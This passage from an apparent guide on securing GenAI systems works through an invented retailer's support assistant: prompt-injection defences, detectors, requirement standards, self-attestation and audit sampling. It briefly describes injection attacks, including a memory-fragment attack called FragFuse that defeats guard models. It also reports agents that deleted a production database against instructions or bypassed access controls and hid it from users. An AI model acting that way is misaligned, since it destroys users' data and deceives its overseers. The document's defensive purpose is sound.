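Percentages are a weak basis for a requirement because an attacker can try again. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, against which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A customer can easily send a hundred tickets, but a daily cap of $5,000 holds however many they send.

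Model makers have reached similar conclusions. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025), and OWASP now advises designers to assume that injection will succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer support employee. Companies expect some customers to lie to support staff and succeed, so their systems cap the refunds an employee can give. OpenAI recommends building in the limits a human would have in the same job.

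### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL shows how far a designer can separate untrusted text from decisions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. One model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools. Text from outside can change a value in the plan, such as an amount or a name, but it can't add a step.

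An attacker who can't add a payment might still change the values in an existing one, such as the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks those labels and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could block any payment whose recipient came from an email.

Published estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite its original results with o3, an OpenAI model, which completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found much larger drops in completion, from about 25 to 51 percentage points across the five models they tested. This may be partly because CaMeL needs a model that can write a complete plan before it receives the data, and most of those five were small, cheap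 models.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper version of the idea for agents that use websites. The method hides reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page behind labelled placeholders. When the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a second, isolated model, which may answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built sites, including one for customer support, agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack succeeded in a separate security test. The security guarantee holds only if somebody has labelled every untrusted part of the page correctly.

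The retailer's two-model assistant works the same way, because the model that can request refunds receives a short form instead of the ticket. The retailer can't copy CaMeL exactly, because CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request, and here the user is a stranger asking for money. But a refund always follows the same few steps, so the retailer's developers can write the plan once, in code. That should avoid much of the penalty that Ma and colleagues measured, although the retailer would have to test this on its own tickets.

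Separation can't stop a customer from simply lying about a working kettle, so the retailer still needs REF-1.

### The Agents Rule of Two

A company can't ask every team to build something like CaMeL, but it can ask them all to apply a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous together:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
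- It can change something or communicate externally.

Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The list is close to the one from Rittenhouse and Johnson that the retailer used for its high tier, but Meta's third item also covers changes inside the company, such as a refund.

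Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and hold private data if a person confirms every booking. A research assistant may read and write anywhere on the web if it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent may change internal systems if filters keep out text from untrusted authors.

Meta published no measurements of how much the rule reduces usefulness. The effect depends on which property a team gives up. The travel assistant needs human approvals, and people make poor approval decisions when there are many requests. The retailer's customers have to wait for an employee when a complaint doesn't fit the form, so the retailer can measure the effect as the share of tickets that end up in the employees' queue.

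The rule also checks only one agent at a time, so a team of agents can break it even though every member passes, as *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) notes. The paper proposes checking the whole team for any agent that can change something and can be reached by both untrusted text and private data.

The retailer's pair of models passes this check as long as the form contains no free text. If a developer later adds a comments box to make replies sound more personal, the customer's words will reach the model that can request refunds, even though neither model has gained a tool or new access to data. A help article containing a manufacturer's text could also bring untrusted text to that model. The standard can therefore require that, in any high-tier system, untrusted text and private data must not both reach a component that can change records or send messages, unless an employee approves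 each action. A reviewer can test this by following the labelled arrows on the reference architecture, which show both of these paths.

Meta warns that following the rule isn't enough. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and a person can still click through a warning without reading it.

### Detectors as a second layer

A detector is still worth having as a backup to these limits. Nasr and colleagues, who broke four detectors, call them a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence because they are easy to install and stop some crude attacks. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly let through. This result doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, because the classifier judged the agent's commands instead of the text the agent had read, and Hyrax's account gives no sign that the attackers had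 adapted to it.

Detectors can also help where limits on actions do nothing. Narisetty and colleagues point out that some injections are meant only to change what the system writes. A doctored help article could make the assistant give customers a fraudster's phone number, and no payment rule would prevent that. Alerts are useful even when the detector misses most attacks. If it flags 40 tickets in an hour instead of the usual two, somebody should look at the refunds from that hour.

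The retailer therefore requires teams to screen incoming text with a detector and record every alert, but doesn't let them cite the detector as evidence for REF-1, REF-2 or REF-3. It also sets a maximum rate of false alarms, measured on its own tickets. A detector as disruptive as PIGuard was in the tests by Ma and colleagues would annoy thousands of honest customers, and the team would soon look for a way to switch it off.

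### Exact and flexible wording

Whoever writes a requirement must choose between exact and flexible wording. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, makes a strong case for exact wording. It warns that ambiguous standards lead teams to different interpretations even within a single enterprise, which creates confusion and security gaps. A rule to "adequately protect" a model's weights, for instance, should instead specify encryption, access controls and network separation with measurable properties. A monitoring rule should set how quickly the system must detect a problem and how many false alarms it may raise.

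This is expert opinion, and the agenda gives no figures for how often teams disagree or how much that harms them. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and might gain from more standards, as the paper discloses. The claim is still plausible, because three teams could sign the sentence about prompt injection for three different reasons.

With exact wording, developers also know when they have finished, and two reviewers are likely to reach the same answer. Teams without a security specialist don't have to guess what "appropriate" means.

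The first argument for flexibility is that systems differ. A $200 refund limit suits a shop that sells kettles, but a jeweller would have to send almost every refund to an employee. Exact rules can also create pointless work. If a standard required a particular detector on every system, a team that had removed all free text from its agent would still have to install it. Worse, an exact rule can become wrong. A company that had made PIGuard mandatory because it blocked every attack in a fixed test would now be requiring a costly tool that adapted attacks can get past.

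Gekker and colleagues accept some of this. They recommend a risk-based method for decisions about new threats that existing requirements don't cover, because rigid checklists become obsolete. Microsoft goes further and wants requirements that leave teams room to adapt.

The exact details that go out of date are mostly amounts, product names and test cases. The outcome to prevent and the boundary where the company stops it change much less often. A company can therefore be strict about the outcome and the boundary in every requirement, and keep the details that go out of date somewhere easier to edit.

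### A stable core with a replaceable annex

The retailer splits its standard into a core, which contains the requirements, and a technical annex, which contains the current values, tools and tests. The earlier wording of REF-1 and REF-3 mixes the two, so the dollar amounts move to the annex. The details in the table are invented.

| Subject | Core requirement | Current annex |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds | The payment service enforces a limit per order and per day | $200 per order and $5,000 per day |
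| Customer's permissions | The order system applies the logged-in customer's permissions | Two test accounts, and 12 requests that the order system must refuse |
| Approval | An employee approves each refund above the limit | Approval expires after 24 hours; no employee handles more than 30 a day |
| Detection | The team screens incoming text and records alerts | Approved detectors and versions; false alarms on at most 1% of tickets |

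The details in the annex are as binding as the core, so teams and reviewers have exact conditions to work with. A change to the core goes through the company's full approval process, which may take months, but the security team and the requirement's owner can change the annex within days if they record the date and the reason. If a new study shows that attackers can get past an approved detector, the team and the owner replace one line in the annex and the requirement stays the same.

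The annex can add flexibility too, by setting different limits for kettles and espresso machines or listing several acceptable ways to meet one requirement. It is also a good place for the worked examples that Microsoft recommends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) has ten cases that a standard's author could adapt, including a customer service chatbot. Each case begins with a simple design that an attacker could exploit and then develops safer ones. Developers may find this format easier to follow than a list of rules.

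Someone under pressure to clear a backlog could raise the refund limit in the annex to $20,000 without changing the core requirement, so the core should set outer bounds. The retailer's core allows the annex to set any limit up to $500 per order, and anything higher needs the finance director's signature. It also forbids exemptions in the annex, because they should go through the exceptions process, where a named person has to accept the risk.

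Some changes are too large for the annex. Giving the assistant a memory, for example, would add a boundary to the reference architecture, and the author would have to repeat the six steps and write a new core requirement.

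## Collecting self-attestations from development teams

The fictional retailer now has requirements that a reviewer can test. Suppose it has two reviewers for its 30 GenAI systems, and a full review takes one reviewer two weeks. The pair would need 30 weeks to review every system once, and by then the first teams will have changed models or added tools. The retailer therefore has each development team test its own system and sign a statement of the results, known as a self-attestation. The reviewers examine the high-tier systems and a sample of the others.

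The builders also know things that a reviewer would have to discover, such as which account the assistant uses to reach the order system, or that a developer connected a new tool last Thursday. The US government made a similar argument when it required attestations from companies that sold it software. In *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, Young (2023), then director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), placed the duty on the maker of the finished product because that company is "best positioned to ensure its security". But the builders are also the people who most want to launch, and much of the procedure exists to deal with that incentive.

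A signature makes one person answerable for the answers and leaves a dated record of what the team knew, though it doesn't itself make the system safer. If the support assistant later leaks customers' addresses, the retailer can look up whether the team had reported the flaw, had tested for it and missed it, or had signed without testing. The retailer would respond to the first with a faster repair, to the second with a better test, and to the third with a conversation with the signer.

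### Who signs, and for what

The signer needs enough authority to delay a launch and enough knowledge to notice a wrong answer, and few people have both. Microsoft divides the job when it collects attestations from its suppliers. Under its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), an authorised representative signs for the whole supplier after consulting people who know the subject, and a separate security contact signs the security section. At the retailer, the assistant's technical lead fills in the form, and the owner of each control confirms the answer about that control. The head of customer service, whose department runs the assistant, signs for the whole system.

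An attestation describes a system at one moment, so the form has to identify that moment. The US form comes with the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and has fields for the product's name, version number and release date. A version number isn't enough for the support assistant, because its behaviour also depends on the model, the tools and the data it reads, so the retailer's form lists all three. GovRAMP (2026), an organisation that works on the security of products sold to governments, similarly has suppliers list every outside model and AI service in a product.

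The form also records the edition of the standard, including the date of the technical annex, because a system that met an old refund limit may not meet the new one.

The team can give four answers.

| Answer | Meaning | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Every part of the requirement holds and every required test passed | Evidence from the current version |
| Not met | Some part fails, or nobody has tested it | What fails, how badly, and when the team expects to fix it |
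| Not applicable | The system has nothing that the requirement could apply to | A specific reason that a reviewer can check |
| Exception | The system fails, but a named person has accepted the risk until a set date | The exception's number, its end date and any temporary measures |

"Not applicable" is the easiest answer to abuse because it lets a team skip a requirement without any test. Microsoft requires suppliers to explain each use of it in a detailed comment, which its staff review. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026), which outside assessors fill in, rules out blanket reasons such as "supplier doesn't process personal data". To exclude the rule on mobile devices, for example, the assessor must write that the supplier doesn't use mobile devices to process Microsoft's data.

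For evidence, the team starts with the tests the author attached to each requirement. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) suggests other material that auditors can request, including threat models, security test reports, tickets for known vulnerabilities and access logs. Teams produce most of this in their ordinary work and can link to it instead of writing something new. Results are better evidence than plans, because a design document that specifies a refund limit doesn't show that the payment service enforces it.

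### The support assistant's attestation

Here is the retailer's form for its assistant. Every detail is invented.

- System: support assistant, release 4.2, risk tier high
- Model: the host's version of 14 October 2026
- Tools: order lookup, refund, reply
- Data: tickets, knowledge base, order records
- Standard: core, second edition; annex of 16 November 2026
- Signed on 1 December 2026 by the technical lead and the head of customer service

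| Requirement | Answer | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| REF-1: refund limits | Met | In tests on 30 November, the payment service paid $200.00, then refused $200.01 on a new order, a second refund on the first order, and a refund that would have broken the daily cap. |
| REF-2: customer's permissions | Not met | The order system refused 11 of the 12 test requests. The twelfth returned a stranger's archived order. |
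| REF-3: employee approval | Met | The payment service refused $250 without approval, with approval for another order, and with approval from the assistant's own account. |
| Detection | Met | The team runs an approved detector, which raised false alarms on 0.6% of 5,000 tickets. |
| Replacing credentials every 30 days | Met | The team replaced them on 29 October and 27 November. |
| Protecting training data | Not applicable | The retailer does not train or fine-tune the model. The host's evidence is on file. |

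A team in a hurry might have rounded 11 out of 12 up to "met". But an attacker needs only the twelfth request, and anybody who found it could collect strangers' addresses. The retailer keeps orders older than two years in an archive that checks the assistant's permissions and ignores the customer's. The archive's developers can't repair it before February, so the team asks for an exception:

- Requirement: REF-2, for archived orders only
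- Risk: a customer obtains a stranger's name and address
- Temporary measure: from 1 December, the application refuses to look up orders older than two years and sends those tickets to an employee
- Accepted by: the operations director, on 3 December 2026
- Ends: 26 February 2027
- Proof of repair: the archive refuses the twelfth test request

The original "not met" answer stays on the form, with the exception's number beside it. Someone outside the team accepts the risk, so that the people who want to keep the assistant running don't approve their own exception. When the exception ends, the retailer switches off the assistant's order lookup unless the archive has passed the test or a more senior manager has renewed the exception. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines recommend a similar record for each problem that auditors find, listing its owner, dates, current status and proof of completion.

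The operations director can excuse the team from the retailer's own requirement but not from data protection law, so the team also searches the logs for archived orders that the assistant has already looked up. If a customer has received somebody else's details, the retailer may have to tell the regulator.

### Changes that call for a new attestation

An annual attestation would miss most of what happens to an AI system in a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's controls call for reviews at least once a year and after "significant changes", which leaves teams to decide what is significant. The retailer lists the changes instead:

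- a new model, or a new version of the same one;
- a new tool, or wider permissions for an existing tool;
- a new data source, including memory;
- a new group of users, for example when an internal assistant opens to customers;
- a security incident, or the end of an exception;
- a revision of the standard that affects the system.

The team answers again only for the requirements that the change could affect. A new model doesn't alter the code in the payment service, so the old evidence for REF-1 still holds, and the team repeats only the tests that involve the model. If the team adds a tool that sends customers gift vouchers, the old evidence is no longer enough, because the assistant could then give away money without requesting a refund. The retailer doesn't ask for new answers after edits to the system prompt, because developers make them every week and no requirement in the standard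 relies on the prompt to stop anything.

For high-tier systems, the team must attest before it releases the change. When a supplier updates its profile, Microsoft gives it 90 days to complete the new tasks. The supplier keeps its existing approvals during that time but doesn't get the new ones until it has completed the tasks. The same arrangement would work for the retailer only if the new tool stayed switched off until somebody had signed the attestation.

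A team can't report a model change it doesn't know about. GovRAMP's form includes questions on whether a customer can delay a model update and whether the customer can return to an earlier version. The retailer should ask its model's host both questions before signing the contract.

### The US government's attestation for suppliers

The best-documented attestation scheme covered ordinary software from outside suppliers, so it can only suggest what might happen when a company's own AI teams sign. It grew out of a presidential order on cybersecurity in May 2021. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) told federal agencies to use outside software only if its producer could attest to secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. Agencies could accept an independent assessment instead.

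Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest. In June 2023, with still no common form, Young reset the deadlines to three months after OMB approved one for critical software and six months for the rest. CISA released its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) on 11 March 2024, 18 months after the first memorandum.

The signer declared that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently did four things:

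- secured the places where it developed and built software;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy;
- kept track of where its components came from, as far as feasible;
- checked for vulnerabilities and dealt with reports of them.

The chief executive or chief operating officer had to sign earlier drafts of the form, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The final version let the chief executive delegate signing to any employee with authority to bind the company. A deliberately false statement could be a crime. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete.

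The attestation also covered future versions of the product until the producer told its government customers that it no longer followed the practices. This saved paperwork but relied on producers to report their own lapses.

Producers that couldn't attest to every practice could instead name the missing ones, describe what they did to reduce the risk, and submit a plan with milestones. From June 2023, however, an agency that accepted such a plan had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software. A supplier that disclosed gaps therefore created work for its customer and risked losing the sale.

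The scheme ended less than two years after the form appeared. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director withdrew both of Young's memoranda in a new one, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now sets its own rules.

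The decision wasn't a complete surprise, because the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects the new ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for suppliers (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

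Vought gave no figures for the burden of attestation, and Young had given none for its benefit, so neither the original order nor its withdrawal is good evidence of whether attestation works.

### What practitioners thought of it

The Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a US research group, asked people on both sides about the scheme at two one-day meetings. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first, held in August 2024 with 14 practitioners from 10 government agencies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) covers the second, held in March 2025 with 18 practitioners from 17 companies. The summaries don't name the speakers and rarely indicate how many people shared a view, so some of these points may be one person's opinion. The participants also came from organisations that invest in software security, which may not be typical.

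Supporters of the scheme liked that it brought security to the attention of senior managers who could fund it, because the chief executive or a delegate had to sign the attestation. Some company participants thought the resulting change of culture was worth more than a checklist. Some suppliers made their products open source to avoid attesting, which pleased the government side because everyone could then inspect the code.

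One government participant called the concept sound but "the execution, not so much". NIST's framework gave guidelines but no definite list to check, some contractors' suppliers resisted or asked for extra money, and nobody was sure which agency had the staff to enforce the rules. Company participants said that "to the best of my knowledge" leaves room for interpretation and that many firms do just enough to comply.

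The form could also take far longer than CISA's estimate. One participant had to attest to a software build system that had been running for more than 30 years, and described gathering the documents as a nightmare. The tools the company wanted to use didn't support its setup. It found one that did, but that tool failed because the company had customised the setup too heavily.

Another participant described a way to avoid the form. Software from before September 2022 needed an attestation only if its producer updated it continuously, as with many online services, or released a major new version, such as a move from 2.5 to 3.0. A company that sold its product in separate releases could therefore keep changing it without an attestation, as long as the first digit of the version number stayed the same. This method seemed to be common knowledge. The retailer's list of triggers closes this gap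 because it refers to changes in the system, regardless of the version number.

Some participants thought attestation was good for a company but hard on the teams that had to carry it out, because the only answers were yes and no. They wanted a company that fell short to be able to acknowledge the standard and commit to improving. Young's rules allowed plans to improve, but the extra steps made them unattractive. This is easier to fix in an internal standard, because no sale depends on the answer.

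### Attestation schemes for AI systems

The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI, a public scheme based on its AI Controls Matrix, in October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At Level 1, a company fills in the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which has questions on each control and a section for justifying the answers with evidence. The company then publishes its answers in an open registry. This level involves no outside audit (Cloud Security Alliance, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*).

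A company can also submit its questionnaire to Valid-AI-ted, an automated check that scores the answers and awards the company a badge if it passes. The check costs $595 but is free for corporate members. The Cloud Security Alliance allows up to ten attempts a year and gives AI-generated feedback. Because the service scores written answers, a company might raise its score by describing the same controls better. Clearer answers help customers, but the badge is not evidence that anyone tested the system.

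Level 2 adds an independent certification or audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, every route to Level 2 includes a scored questionnaire, so the auditor's work supplements the company's own account. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, was the first company to submit both a questionnaire and a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. The retailer could use such entries to compare suppliers, but it couldn't learn from them whether its own refund limit works.

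Microsoft is stricter with companies that supply it with AI systems. Each must attest to the AI section of Microsoft's supplier requirements and obtain either an independent assessment of that section or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For some other work with confidential data, Microsoft accepts the supplier's attestation alone. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for attesting gets a "Red" status, which blocks new orders covered by the programme. The programme's staff cannot extend the deadline.

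The AI section has 13 requirements, with headings such as incident response, risk assessment and monitoring. No heading mentions prompt injection or the permissions of an agent's tools, although a supplier's risk assessment could cover both. *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, reports that the current version dropped an earlier requirement to have a red team attack the system and to fix what it found before deployment. A supplier could apparently now pass without ever attacking its own product, so a company that buys from one should ask about red teaming separately.

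Microsoft's assessors can choose among four answers: compliant, conflict with local law, conflict with the contract, and does not apply. They can't answer "not met", and the supplier must fix any failure before the assessor's letter goes to Microsoft. That suits a buyer deciding whether to place an order. On an internal form, the same options would hide the unmet requirements that the security team needs to know about.

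### How attestations go wrong

If the form had offered only "yes" and "no", the assistant's team would have had to report 11 successful tests out of 12 as either complete success or complete failure, and many people would pick "yes". The retailer's form avoids this by defining "met" as every test passed and by leaving room for the actual result. GovRAMP instead follows many of its yes-or-no questions with a request for a description of fewer than 500 characters. A requirement that often produces partial answers may contain two conditions. If it does, the author should split it.

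Some people sign without knowing whether the answers are true. A chief executive with hundreds of products can't check them all, and the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" gives an unscrupulous executive a reason not to ask. The retailer's form therefore names the person who supplied each answer. Before signing, the head of customer service picks two answers and has the team repeat the tests that support them in front of her. This takes perhaps 20 minutes, and a team that expects it will probably prepare more carefully.

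A company participant in the 2025 meeting said that when teams didn't do security work they had agreed to, the business side had nearly always denied them the time. After managers required someone from the business to attend the meetings where teams chose their security practices, completion rose from 40% to 90%. This is one company's experience, and Lin and colleagues give no further details, but it supports having the head of a business department sign alongside the technical lead.

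From the second year onwards, teams may copy last year's answers to save time, or have a language model write plausible new ones in seconds. The retailer therefore starts each form with blank answers, and accepts evidence only if it shows the date and the current release. However, if 20 agents reach their tools through the same gateway, the gateway's owner attests to it once and the 20 teams refer to that attestation, because they don't run the gateway and would be guessing if they had to describe it.

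Penalties are harder to get right. If a "not met" delays a launch by six weeks and a false "met" delays nothing, teams benefit from lying, at least until somebody checks. The retailer therefore doesn't count self-reported failures against a team's bonus or its manager's targets, but it treats a knowingly false "met" as a disciplinary matter. Participants in the 2025 meeting also recommended having each team choose one to three things to improve every three months, rather than dwelling on how badly it is doing.

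A team that admits a failure should be able to expect help with the repair, though candour can't excuse everything. The retailer would still have shut off access to the archive if the team had found no safe workaround. Managers should also avoid setting a target of 100% "met", because teams can reach it most easily by changing their answers. They should probably look more closely at a department with 15 systems and no reported failures all year.

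Teams can also come to rely too much on exceptions. Young allowed waivers of the federal rules only in exceptional circumstances and for a fixed period. The retailer requires a more senior signature for each renewal, so a manager who keeps postponing a repair eventually has to explain the delay to the chief executive. If six teams ask for an exception to the same requirement, the standard's author should find out whether the requirement is wrong.

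## Checking attestations and whether compliance reduces harm

The hypothetical retailer now has 30 signed forms, one for each GenAI system. Some of the answers will be wrong, because teams make mistakes and because falsely answering "met" can speed up a launch. The two reviewers can't repeat every test, so they have to decide which answers to check and how.

### Five ways to check an answer

The table lists five methods, roughly in order of strength and cost. The costs are invented.

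| Method | Cost to the retailer | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 1 hour per system | Whether a contract, an exception or a named owner exists | Whether the live system matches the documents |
| Automated configuration check | 5 days to write, then almost nothing | Permissions, model versions, the age of credentials | How the model behaves |
| Sampled audit | 2 hours per answer | Whether a reviewer who repeats the team's test gets the same result | The answers outside the sample |
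| Adversarial testing | 10 days per system | Whether a skilled attacker can cause a forbidden outcome in that time | Whether a better attacker could |
| Outside audit | 4 weeks and $60,000 | Whether somebody with no stake in the launch agrees | Anything outside the auditor's contract |

For the support assistant, a reviewer can check the answer about training data against the contract with the model's host, which shows who trains the model. The reviewer can also confirm from documents that the operations director accepted the exception for archived orders. Checking REF-1, the requirement that limits automatic refunds, requires testing the payment service.

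An automated check reads the live settings and can run every night, so it would catch a new tool that a developer connected the day after the team signed the attestation. It is also the best method for checking the rule on replacing credentials every 30 days, since it only has to compare two dates. But it reads only the settings its author thought of, and would miss a second account that can also pay refunds.

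In a sampled audit, the reviewer picks some answers and repeats the tests behind them. The reviewer can test REF-1 directly by asking the payment service for a $200.01 refund. For REF-3, which requires an employee to approve larger refunds, the reviewer has to test both whether the payment service waits for approval and whether employees reject false requests that the retailer plants in their queue.

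Adversarial testers choose their own methods, so they can find attacks that no requirement covers. The retailer needs them to test its detector and anything else that depends on the model's behaviour.

An outside audit adds independence, but an outsider who only reads documents learns less about the refund limit than an employee who tests it. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic security, keeps the two apart. As DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) explains, both levels of the scheme cover the same five groups of technical controls. At the lower level, a certification body verifies the organisation's own assessment. The higher level adds independent tests on a sample of its systems. (DSIT is the government's science and technology department.)

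A company can also wait to check attestations until something goes wrong. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models an insurer that sets premiums by what customers report about their security, and may audit a customer who makes a claim. Customers weigh a cheaper premium against the penalty for exaggerating. The retailer could recheck a system's whole form after any incident. This takes little work because incidents are rare, but it can only deter false answers, since the reviewer finds them after the harm has happened.

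### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

Before choosing a method, the reviewer needs to know what enforces the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a September paper from IBM Research, distinguishes hard enforcement from soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, like code that checks whether an account may open a database. Soft enforcement relies on a model, so it is not guaranteed.

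Code can enforce a strict rule, such as a list of forbidden words, but only soft methods exist for a fuzzy rule such as "Don't flatter the user." Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement for fuzzy rules. She objects when teams merely ask the model to follow a strict rule that code could enforce, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In her main example, a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. Ordinary access controls on the database could have blocked the command.

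A team at the retailer could make the same mistake by writing "never refund more than $200" in the system prompt and answering "met" to REF-1. The assistant might then refuse large refunds in every demonstration, but the direct test of the payment service would expose the problem.

Soft rules can fail even without an attacker. Baracaldo cites an experiment in which agents met simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agent then did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. In more than half of the dangerous cases, it never told the user. A reviewer should therefore rely on logs from the tools rather than the agent's own account.

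Adding a second model as a guard doesn't guarantee that a rule is enforced. An attack called FragFuse, which plants pieces of an instruction in an agent's memory, got past prompt-based access rules in four agents. It also defeated three separate guard systems built on language models.

Baracaldo's distinction between hard and soft rules is useful to a reviewer because the two need different amounts of testing. A few well-chosen tests can show whether a hard rule works, provided that every request has to pass through the code that enforces it. A soft rule needs many trials, which give only an estimate of how reliably it works. Her paper is one researcher's survey and framework, and she doesn't measure how many companies depend on prompts for strict rules.

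### How Google and Microsoft check their own systems

Google treats checking as a permanent operation, which it calls security assurance. Grzelak and colleagues describe the four functions behind it:

- Vulnerability management scans code, storage and AI training systems for known weaknesses.
- Detection and response looks for attacks that have got past the controls, and contains them.
- Threat intelligence studies outside attackers and their methods.
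- Red teaming attacks Google's own systems.

All four send their findings to each other and to the people who make repairs. For example, threat intelligence might describe a technique that criminals have started to use. The red team tries it on Google's products, and vulnerability management builds an automatic test for whatever worked, which takes much less effort to repeat. The retailer can do this on a small scale. If its testers find a gift message that makes the assistant request a refund, they can add that message to the nightly checks.

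Google also attacks whole products in simulated environments, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. It also requires outside suppliers to formally validate their own testing and repairs. Grzelak and colleagues don't report how many weaknesses were found or incidents avoided, so their paper is better evidence of how a large company organises this work than of how well it succeeds.

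In 2024 Microsoft described its move to a "continuous SDL", a version of its Security Development Lifecycle that measures security throughout development. Microsoft used to ship products once or twice a year, but its cloud services can now change several times a day. A compliance engine collects data from developers' tools and checks whether a product meets each requirement. It stores the data behind each result, so a reviewer who doubts that a requirement was met can look at the data without asking the team.

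One of the engine's sources is CodeQL, which searches code for security flaws without running it. In pilot deployments, teams resolved 92% of the resulting tasks in good time, and adoption among the pilot services rose by 77%. These figures measure repairs and uptake, so they don't show whether the services had fewer incidents.

Automated checks also need updating when requirements change. In 2023 Microsoft added six requirements to the SDL, retired six and made major updates to 19, so up to 25 requirements may have needed a new or rewritten check. Microsoft says it may never fully automate some controls. The SDL has covered AI since February 2026, but Microsoft hasn't published the requirements, so outsiders can't tell how many of the AI rules the engine can test.

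### How many answers to sample

Suppose the retailer's standard grows to 20 requirements, so there are 600 answers across 30 systems, and 5% of those answers are false. Each answer a reviewer picks at random then has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all *n* answers in a sample are true is 0.95^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

Even if a sample of *n* answers contains no false ones, some of the unchecked answers may be false. The reviewer can set an upper bound on the false rate by finding the rate *p* at which such a sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* is about 3, and the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

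| Answers checked | Chance of finding a false one, if 5% are false | Upper bound on the false rate, if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51% | 21% |
| 30 | 79% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The shortcut slightly overestimates the bound for small samples (the exact bound for 14 answers is 19%). Even if all 59 answers in a sample are true, about 30 of the 600 could still be false. Sampling can reveal that a company has a problem, but it won't find every false answer, so the reviewer should check more answers after finding the first false one.

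The figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every false answer in the sample. If reading documents exposes only half of them, a reviewer who checks 59 answers has a 78% chance of finding a false one. If the reviewer finds none, the false rate could still be as high as about 10%.

False answers may come in clusters, because a team that is careless with one answer is likely to be careless with others. If two teams gave all 30 false answers, 15 each, a reviewer who checked every answer for three random systems would check 60 answers but have only a 19% chance of picking at least one of those teams. Checking two random answers from every system also makes 60, and has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one false answer. The second plan takes more time because the reviewer has to learn something about 30 systems, but the retailer could have each team repeat the two tests while the reviewer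 watches.

A random sample gives a chatbot that recommends kettles the same weight as an agent that pays out money. Suppose six of the 30 systems are in the high tier, with 120 answers between them, and reviewers can check 60 answers in total. A proportional sample would include 12 high-tier answers. If 5% of answers in each group are false, reviewers would have a 46% chance of finding at least one false answer in the high tier and a 91% chance among the other systems. Checking 40 high-tier answers and 20 others would change those chances to 87% and 64%.

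The exchange is worthwhile if a false answer in the high tier would cost much more, for example when an attacker can take $5,000 a day. The retailer goes further and reviews every high-tier system, which takes its two reviewers six weeks.

### Why one passed attack test proves little

An attack test on a model is a sample, because the model's outputs vary from run to run. If a hidden instruction works on the invented assistant three times in ten, a single test will miss the weakness 70% of the time, but ten tests will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

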